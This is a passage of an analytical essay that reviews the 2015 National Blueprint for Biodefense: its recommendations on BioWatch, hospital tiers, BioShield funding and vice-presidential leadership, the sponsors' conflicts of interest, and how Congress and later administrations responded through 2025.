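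The system has other weaknesses besides the delay. It can detect a pathogen only if the wind carries it to a sampler, and sampling kills the organisms, so the laboratory cannot tell whether they were alive when collected. The system also struggles to distinguish harmful pathogens from ordinary airborne bacteria. When a test came back positive, federal agencies often disagreed about what to do and did not always consult the local officials who would have to act.

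The department had tried to buy an automated replacement, Generation 3, that would have cut detection time to under six hours. It abandoned the purchase in April 2014 after problems with testing and cost. GAO then reviewed the existing equipment and found, according to ASIS International, that the department had rushed the system into service without proper testing and still could not say with confidence what types and sizes of attack the system would detect. BioWatch had by then cost more than $1 billion.

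GAO advised the department not to pursue upgrades until it had established what the current system could do. The panel wanted Congress to fund a new system and the department to replace the old detectors within five years or remove them from service (31). GAO's sequence was more careful, since officials can't tell how much a new system would add until they know how well the old detectors work. But the panel's deadline would have stopped the department from running a poor system indefinitely while it waited for a better one.

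The deadline passed in October 2020 with BioWatch still running. The laboratories had better tests, but the samplers were old, and the department had not set clear requirements for the program meant to replace them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense then asked Congress to stop paying for BioWatch until someone proved that a replacement worked.

### Emergency workers and local grants

The panel argued that emergency workers would stay home if they felt unprotected (15). It cited a survey in which 20 percent of paramedics said they would remain on duty without a vaccine and protective gear, compared with 91 percent if they had both. People may behave differently in a crisis than they say they will, but the gap is large.

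The government was throwing away hundreds of thousands of expiring doses of anthrax vaccine each month. Congress authorized a program in 2016 to offer such doses to emergency workers. A trial began in Mississippi and Missouri in 2019 and had reached more than 1,000 volunteers by September 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rejected the related idea of keeping antibiotic kits in workers' homes because it worried about drug resistance and about children and pets getting into the kits.

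Recommendation 17 concerns the federal grants that pay for local disease-tracking systems, laboratories and emergency training. These grants had fallen from $940 million in fiscal 2002 to $661 million in fiscal 2015, and the panel wanted to reverse the decline. Its action item called on Congress to provide at least the authorized amount or the President's request, whichever was higher. The authorized amount was $641.9 million and the request for fiscal 2016 was $643.6 million, so Congress could have followed the action item and still cut the grants by $17.4 million.

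The panel meant something more ambitious. Its accompanying text called the President's request a minimum and said that ending the "downward slide" was more important. But officials and auditors check the action item, so it should have used the previous year's appropriation as the floor. Congress did exceed the request for 2016. By fiscal 2021 it was providing $695 million, $10 million above a new authorized level but about a quarter below the 2002 figure, even before adjusting for inflation.

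### A tiered hospital system

Before the 2014 Ebola outbreak, federal planning assumed that every hospital should be ready to manage patients with a disease like Ebola, but the vast majority were not. The CDC responded by dividing hospitals into three tiers, so that most needed only to identify a possible case and arrange a transfer.

The panel wanted to extend this model to all dangerous infections (21). Every hospital would be able to recognize an unusual disease, stabilize a patient within 48 hours and then quickly refer them. Higher-tier hospitals would offer increasingly specialized care, as they already do for trauma, burns and strokes. Each tier would have its own accreditation standards, and Medicare and Medicaid payments would depend on meeting them.

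The plan depended on the payments because federal grants for hospital preparedness came to about 0.01 percent of national health spending, too little to persuade many hospitals to maintain staff and equipment for a rare emergency. The federal office that ran the grants also kept 7 to 10 percent for administration, so the panel proposed a cap (19).

The government built parts of this system. A 2016 rule tied Medicare and Medicaid payments to some emergency planning (20). The health department started regional trials at Massachusetts General Hospital and Nebraska Medicine in 2019 and added Denver in 2020. It also used emergency COVID-19 money to extend the Ebola treatment network to other dangerous pathogens. But by January 2021 the system had no national tiers and no payments linked to them. The CDC and the Department of Labor were still issuing separate infection-control guidance, so hospital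 workers had to consult both sets (18).

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense presented the pandemic as evidence for a tiered hospital system. Small hospitals in states such as Missouri and North Dakota ran short of staff and supplies, and they had no central system for finding their patients beds elsewhere. This is good evidence for coordinating transfers and sharing supplies, but weaker evidence for the trauma model, which works because only a few patients need the specialist centers at any one time. A pandemic can fill those centers too, leaving other hospitals with nowhere to refer patients.

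### Buying and delivering countermeasures

From fiscal 2004 to 2013, the government spent about $6 billion on the advanced development and purchase of medical countermeasures. Twelve products reached the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs and medical supplies. The panel called this efficient, since bringing a single commercial drug to market can cost more than $2 billion. This comparison makes the program look more efficient than it was, because the $6 billion excludes early research, which NIH funded from a separate budget. The panel also thought twelve was far too few and believed the number could double by 2018 with enough money.

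The ten-year BioShield fund expired at the end of fiscal 2013, and Congress began funding the program one year at a time, in much smaller amounts. Companies no longer had an assured market, and the government lost a reserve it could use against an unexpected threat without waiting for Congress.

The panel estimated that by 2018 BioShield could fall as much as $1.53 billion short of the amounts Congress had authorized. Those amounts are not an independent estimate of what the country needed to buy. The panel recommended funding the programs at the authorized levels immediately and setting up another ten-year fund (28). Congress would give up some yearly control over the money, though, and might have to commit it before the national strategy had identified which products mattered most.

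Recommendation 29 dealt with delays in contracting. A separate office in the health department negotiated BARDA's contracts, and the panel wanted BARDA to negotiate them itself. It also wanted BARDA to make more use of its power to sign flexible agreements outside the usual purchasing rules, which it had used for only one partnership apart from its Ebola work. The panel also wanted OMB to stop reviewing BioShield purchases. That review dated from 2004, when one department held the money and another ran the program. By 2015, the health department did both.

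The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense reported that the BioShield fund doubled in fiscal 2016, and in March 2016 a Senate committee approved a bill covering BARDA's contracting authority and OMB's review. But the ten-year fund did not return, and in 2021 the commission called recent funding increases modest and was still asking for multiyear funding. The health department later projected a large shortfall for fiscal 2023 to 2027, which covers much more than BioShield but suggests that the underlying problem persisted.

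The panel also made recommendations for getting countermeasures to people. New York City had practiced so often that it could open its dispensing sites hours before federal supplies arrived, so the panel wanted the CDC to store some supplies there and in other well-prepared cities (23). The CDC began planning to do this in New York in 2016. The panel also called for a broader distribution framework (22), but it did not exist when COVID-19 vaccines became available. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense praised how quickly scientists had developed the vaccines, but found state and local governments poorly prepared to distribute millions of doses.

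### The sponsors' interests

Sixteen organizations paid for the panel's work, and several stood to gain from its advice on countermeasures. Emergent BioSolutions sold the government an anthrax vaccine, Bavarian Nordic sold it a smallpox vaccine, and SIGA Technologies sold it a smallpox drug. More funding for BioShield and the stockpile would have given the government more to spend on products like these.

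Companies also helped inform the panel. Emergent's chief executive spoke at the fourth meeting in a session on the need for countermeasures. The chief executive of Elusys Therapeutics, another sponsor, evidently presented the findings of the outside workshop on countermeasures. The other three presenters came from the groups that ran the other workshops, which is the basis for this inference.

In Appendix E of A National Blueprint for Biodefense, the panel names all its sponsors and thanks them for their "substantial support", but it does not say how much each gave or which ones sold products to the government. A reader cannot tell whether most of the money came from these companies or from sponsors with nothing to sell, such as the Open Philanthropy Project and the Smith Richardson Foundation.

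The panel's main argument for public spending was that countermeasures have a "limited-to-no commercial market". This is largely true, regardless of who paid for the report, since hardly anyone buys a smallpox drug in an ordinary year. But it also worsens the conflict of interest, because a company with one customer depends heavily on that customer's budget. The government must buy these products because there is so little commercial demand, but that doesn't establish how many it should buy or at what price.

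Some of the advice went against the sponsors' interests. The panel criticized stockpiling as expensive and inefficient and wanted more money for technologies that could produce new vaccines quickly (27), which might eventually have reduced demand for existing products. There is no direct evidence that sponsors shaped the recommendations. Still, the panel proposed that BARDA and industry work out together which further incentives companies should receive, and it wanted to remove OMB's check on purchases. The panel did not provide the independent estimate of costs and benefits that both proposals needed.

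## How Congress, experts and later administrations responded

Members of Congress from both parties accepted the panel's account of the weaknesses in US biodefense, but many doubted its main recommendation, that the Vice President lead the effort. Congress later required a national biodefense strategy, and Presidents Trump and Biden each issued one. Neither gave the Vice President the standing role the panel wanted, although Trump put Mike Pence in charge of the federal response to COVID-19 after the virus had reached the country.

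### The Senate's questions

Ron Johnson, the Republican chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, thought the case for unified leadership was strong and expected it to save money by ending duplicate programs. He also asked whether the panel had consulted the sitting Vice President, Joe Biden. It had not, though according to the committee, Lieberman had notified Biden's chief of staff and sent a copy of the report the afternoon before, and had heard nothing back. The panel had some knowledge of the office through I. Lewis Libby, once Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, whom it listed among its "ex officio" members, who were unpaid advisers.

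Johnson then asked how a unified budget would work, and whether the money would move to the White House for the Vice President to hand out. Lieberman answered that "we did not dig down on that" and thought Johnson's version was one possibility. Ridge described a process closer to the Blueprint's text. Cabinet secretaries would draw up their requests as usual, and the Vice President would compare them with the strategy and settle the differences before the President's budget went to Congress. The unified budget was a central proposal, and the co-chairs should have agreed on how it would work.

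Thomas Carper, the committee's senior Democrat, planned to raise the idea with Biden and asked the witnesses to rehearse the conversation. Lieberman imagined a reluctant Vice President asking whether this was the first step to becoming a "Super Czar." He also said the panel's legal research suggested that Congress could not order a Vice President to take the job, so the recommendation was in effect an appeal to the President.

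Carper also wanted a "Plan B" in case neither the President nor the Vice President was interested. Lieberman suggested an official on the White House staff, the kind of post that the Blueprint had found too weak. Carper pointed out that a recent law let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding directives to other agencies on information security. That law is an exception to the panel's view that one department cannot lead its equals, though it is easier to tell an agency to secure its computers than to give up part of its budget.

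Ridge's best evidence that the Vice President should lead biodefense came from his own time in the White House. Before the Department of Homeland Security existed, he asked much of the cabinet to give up parts of their agencies to a new border agency. Everyone except Paul O'Neill, the Treasury secretary, refused. Months later, President Bush told the same people that he was sending Congress a bill to create the department, and all of them supported it. Because it was the President who changed their minds, the story supports the panel's recommendation only if cabinet members believe that the Vice President is carrying out the President's wishes.

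Heidi Heitkamp, a Democrat from North Dakota, thought the panel had focused too much on the domestic response. She said that most pandemics begin abroad and that no single person or body was accountable for the international response. Lieberman conceded that the panel had mainly assumed the country must be ready to deal with a disease once it arrived. The panel's last recommendation did call for an international response system, but when Johnson asked whether the World Health Organization could run one, Lieberman said the panel had not examined that question in depth.

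### The House's alternatives

Lieberman and Ridge testified before the House homeland security committee on 3 November 2015. The committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, had already been pressing for a different solution, restoring the post of special assistant to the President for biodefense. According to the hearing transcript, *Defending Against Bioterrorism* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2016), Lieberman called a presidential assistant "not a bad suggestion" but said the post lacked enough weight. He said the panel had "backed into" choosing the Vice President because every alternative seemed too weak.

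Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a problem of accountability. Congress supervises officials partly by questioning them, and Thompson had never seen a Vice President testify. Ridge replied that department heads and OMB's director could explain the plan and the spending. Lieberman admitted that accountability was an "obvious problem" but thought the advantages outweighed it. Their answer covers routine oversight but works less well for disputes between departments, because the Vice President would decide those and Congress could not question him or her about them.

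Thompson also doubted that the country lacked a leadership structure. Two presidential directives, a national response plan and a 2006 law had already set out who should lead in a biological emergency, but the Obama administration appointed an Ebola czar anyway. On this view, the problem in 2014 was that officials ignored the existing arrangements. The panel's best answer is that those arrangements mostly covered emergencies and left nobody in charge between them.

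James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a compromise in which Congress could withhold money until the President filled the neglected post of White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction with a Senate-confirmed official. That official could then work full time under the Vice President. Lieberman agreed at once and noted that the official could also testify, which would meet Thompson's objection. This version was better than the Blueprint's because it added someone with time for the work and a duty to answer to Congress. It still depended on the President, who could appoint a coordinator and then ignore their advice.

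Brian Higgins, a New York Democrat, asked which agency should lead if the Vice President did not. Lieberman chose the Department of Homeland Security and admitted bias, because he had helped create it and Ridge had been its first secretary. He added that some of the CDC's statements during the Ebola outbreak had not inspired confidence.

Two Republicans were more worried about execution. Curt Clawson of Florida had once come home from India with dengue fever, which doctors at a well-known hospital failed to recognize. He noted that the federal government does not own most of the health system and asked how it could direct people it did not control. Ridge replied that a strategy had to come first. That is true, but a Vice President has no more power over a private hospital than a cabinet secretary does. Neither co-chair mentioned the panel's proposal to tie Medicare and Medicaid payments to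 preparedness, which would have been a better reply.

Scott Perry of Pennsylvania asked what legislators themselves should do. Ridge answered that once a strategy existed, committees would have to resist cabinet secretaries who asked for money outside it. He called this the biggest institutional challenge for Congress and said he had made such requests himself as a secretary.

### Who was independent

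Leonard Cole was the only witness at the House hearing from outside the panel. He directed a program at Rutgers New Jersey Medical School on terror medicine, the medical response to terrorist attacks. Cole praised the Blueprint as excellent and agreed that someone with full presidential authority should oversee biodefense. But in written testimony he questioned whether the Vice President, the Blueprint's choice, would understand the subject and have enough time for it. Langevin's full-time deputy is the best answer to both doubts.

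Cole also criticized the Blueprint for working from the top down and barely addressing the training of ordinary doctors and nurses, who would probably see the first victims of an attack. He had an interest in such training because he ran a course of the kind he recommended, but victims of the 2001 anthrax letters did go to doctors' offices and emergency rooms, which supports his point. Lieberman later told the committee that Cole's advice was "critically important."

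Cole also worried less than the panel about delays in delivering medicine. A committee member was troubled that New York City had once been ready to hand out drugs four hours before federal supplies arrived. Cole replied that many diseases take days to make people ill after exposure, so a four-hour delay would often do little harm. He thought recognizing the disease early mattered more.

Most of the other early testimony came from people connected with the panel. Kenneth Wainstein, a panel member, and Gerald Parker, an ex officio member, were the witnesses at the House Committee on Armed Services hearing *Outside Views on Biodefense for the Department of Defense* on 3 February 2016, according to the Atlantic Council's *Testimony to House Committee on Armed Services* (2016).

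Nine days later, Shalala and James Greenwood represented the panel before an oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Greenwood was also president and chief executive of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade association (BIO, 2016). The panel recommended more federal money for drug and vaccine development and new incentives for companies, which could benefit the industry he represented.

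Shalala (2016), in *Statement for the Record*, made the broadest claim for central leadership, arguing that a single leader could have prevented or reduced weaknesses in the rules for dangerous pathogens, in global disease surveillance and in the response to health crises. The claim about crises is plausible, because confusion over who was in charge hampered the Ebola response. The claim is less convincing for the laboratory failures. A Vice President could have ordered a better inspection system, but probably would not have discovered the smallpox vials forgotten in a laboratory's cold storage room.

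Shalala also suggested a cheaper way to distribute medicine in an emergency. Community pharmacies already have supply chains, experience dispensing drugs and customers who know where to find them, so they could take on some of the work planners had assigned to the national stockpile. This idea did not require a new leader, and it partly answered Clawson's question about working through organizations the government does not own.

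### Attacks and outbreaks in one plan

Cole supported the panel's decision to treat deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks together. He cited University Hospital in Newark, which had observed about 18 travelers with suspected Ebola from the city's airport, none of whom turned out to be infected. A World Health Organization official had called the hospital a model for others, yet it could hold only one or two such patients at a time. More beds would help whether a disease came from a terrorist or from nature. Cole added that natural epidemics are certain, whereas an attack is only likely, so measures that help with both should win support from people who worry about either.

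This argument is convincing for hospitals, vaccines and the training of doctors. It is weaker for air samplers in cities or for working out who carried out an attack, which are much less useful in an ordinary epidemic. A single plan can also force a choice between preparing for attacks and fighting epidemics when money is short. In February 2016, according to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, President Obama asked to use funds meant for countermeasures against officially designated threats to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus then spreading through the Americas. By April his administration planned to redirect almost $600 million from other programs, including some money originally meant for Ebola. A unified budget would have made it easier to see what those programs lost, but officials would still have had to choose what to fund.

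The co-chairs weakened their case by claiming, in their joint statement to the House committee, that the Syrian government's chemical attacks in 2013 had proved the 2008 commission's forecast correct. The forecast was about terrorists, but Bashar al-Assad was a head of state using his own arsenal.

Lieberman told the committee he was surprised that the country had suffered no significant biological attack since 2001. Cole's explanation was that al-Qaeda had tried to develop anthrax, but strains differ greatly in how deadly they are, and wind and sunlight can make an agent useless after release. He still considered the danger serious, because one success after many failures could be enough.

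Cole warned that a casual reader "might feel overwhelmed" by the number of problems and proposals in the report. The panel answered that the recommendations depended on one another. Ridge said, for example, that a plan to distribute drugs is of little use if nobody has developed them. This dependence explains why the list was long, but it gave legislators little help in deciding which recommendations to take up after those on leadership.

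### The health department's answer

Senator Johnson's Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs called federal officials to respond on 14 April 2016. Carper said there had been a meeting with Biden and the co-chairs, adding only that "we will see where that leads." The transcript is in the committee's *The Federal Perspective on the State of Our Nation's Biodefense* (2017).

Richard Hatchett, BARDA's acting director, acknowledged gaps in preparedness but disagreed that nobody was in charge of the medical response. He said the law gave that role to the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response, who also chaired the interagency body that plans medical countermeasures. Regulators had approved at least 23 BARDA-supported products, five of them in the past year. Seventeen products had entered the national stockpile under Project BioShield, and he expected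 seven more by the end of fiscal 2018.

Hatchett's figures show that an interagency body can achieve a good deal without a Vice President leading it, when it has money and a defined task. However, they overstate progress against biological threats because they include treatments for burns and radiation sickness. His claim was also narrower than the panel's complaint, which covered the whole field of biodefense. The assistant secretary had no authority over farm inspections, intelligence or military research.

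### A strategy with a different leader

Congress acted on the panel's call for a national strategy before its call for centralized leadership. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, which Obama signed in December 2016, required the secretaries of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture to jointly produce a national biodefense strategy and a plan for carrying it out. The panel had wanted a single official with authority over all four to write the strategy.

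The Trump administration published the National Biodefense Strategy in September 2018. Like the Blueprint, it covered deliberate, accidental and natural threats. A presidential memorandum issued with it made the Secretary of Health and Human Services chair of a steering committee of cabinet members, while the national security adviser coordinated policy. The memorandum also told agencies to report their biodefense activities every year, so that officials could compare them with the strategy and use the results in setting budgets. This came close to the annual data call in Recommendation 4. But the memorandum departed from the panel's advice on leadership by asking one department to lead its equals, an arrangement the panel believed had failed for pandemic influenza.

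GAO reviewed the new system in *National Biodefense Strategy* (February 2020). It found that the agencies had begun to collect the right information but had no clear process for making joint decisions. They had not settled who would decide to shift resources between agencies or who would enforce the decision. The panel had wanted to give the Vice President these powers. GAO's finding supports the panel's diagnosis, but GAO recommended clearer rules for the steering committee, which might also have solved the problem.

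After the Ebola outbreak, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense in the National Security Council staff. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged it into another directorate. Former officials disagreed about how much capacity the government lost, but the episode fits the panel's warning that such offices seldom survive a change of administration intact.

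### What the Pence case can show

Trump announced a coronavirus task force in January 2020 under Alex Azar, the health secretary. On 26 February, more than a month after the first confirmed American case, he put Vice President Pence in charge of it. The panel had proposed a similar role for the Vice President less than five years earlier.

Pence's role only partly resembled the one the panel had proposed. The panel wanted the Vice President to make agencies fix their weaknesses in the years before a crisis. Pence inherited a strategy that the health secretary was supposed to carry out, a stockpile with too few masks and a testing program already in trouble. His role was closer to a czar's because he was appointed after the emergency had begun. His appointment therefore cannot show whether a standing role would have left the country better prepared.

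In April 2020 the CDC advised Americans to wear cloth face coverings, and Trump, announcing the advice, said he would not wear one himself. The panel had assumed that a Vice President can speak for the President, but Pence's position gave him no means of settling a difference between the President and the government's own health agency. A special assistant or a cabinet secretary would have had the same difficulty. The episode suggests that the leader's title matters less than the President's support, as Ridge's story about the cabinet also suggested.

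Operation Warp Speed, the most successful part of the federal response to COVID-19, also did not follow the panel's model. It was a joint program of the health and defense departments that paid for the development and manufacture of vaccines. It had a narrow goal, a great deal of money and strong backing from the President. Those conditions are rare in ordinary years, when the panel expected its system to do most of its work, so Warp Speed is not good evidence that departments will cooperate without a leader above them.

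### Counting what was done

The panel tracked whether the government carried out its recommendations. A year after publication, it reported "limited progress to date" and urged the incoming Trump administration to put biodefense leadership in place. In its 2021 review, the panel, by then renamed a commission, sorted its 87 action items by whether the government had completed them, made partial progress, taken no action or acted only because of an emergency. It judged only a handful complete and most partially complete.

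These counts are useful as a rough guide. They treat every action item alike, so moving one laboratory to the FBI counts as much as writing a national strategy. The partial category can cover anything from a draft rule to a nearly finished program. The commission was also judging the government on advice it had written and was still promoting.

Even when a recommendation was carried out, the panel did not necessarily cause it, because some of the ideas were in circulation before the Blueprint appeared. Peter King, a New York Republican, told the House hearing that the House had already passed his bill to offer anthrax vaccine to emergency workers. The House had also passed two bills that year from Martha McSally, an Arizona Republican, on sharing intelligence with local responders, the second one the day before the hearing. Lieberman remarked that her legislation anticipated the panel's recommendations.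 Some of the panel's staff had previously worked for the committee that held the hearing. The panel more plausibly influenced the 2016 strategy requirement, which came a year after the Blueprint and matched one of its main demands, but the 2008 commission and others had been asking for similar things.

### After the pandemic

President Biden appointed a White House coordinator for COVID-19 and did not make Vice President Harris responsible for biodefense. In October 2022 his administration replaced the 2018 strategy with a new one and assigned the national security adviser to oversee it. This moved leadership from a department to the White House, as the panel had wanted, but to a staff member instead of the vice president. Congress did not provide the $88 billion over five years that Biden had requested for pandemic preparedness.

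In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President. Its director advises the President and coordinates federal agencies' work on pandemics and other biological threats. McCaul and Langevin had proposed a similar role in 2015, a full-time White House position established by law. Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, became the office's first director in 2023.

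The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published its update, *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), in spring 2024, with 36 recommendations, three more than the original. The update is dedicated to Lieberman, who had died shortly before. Four of the six original panel members were still serving, and three people had joined them, including Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration. The commission also issued a handbook of suggested hearings, *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024), subtitled "We Are Still Dangerously Unprepared." In the 2015 report, suggested hearings had been covered in an appendix.

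The second Trump administration left the new pandemic office largely without staff in 2025. Congress had created this White House office by law, as it had a White House post in 2007 that a President also declined to use. The administration instead placed biosecurity under the National Security Council and chose Parker, the panel's former ex officio member, to lead the work. He resigned that July.
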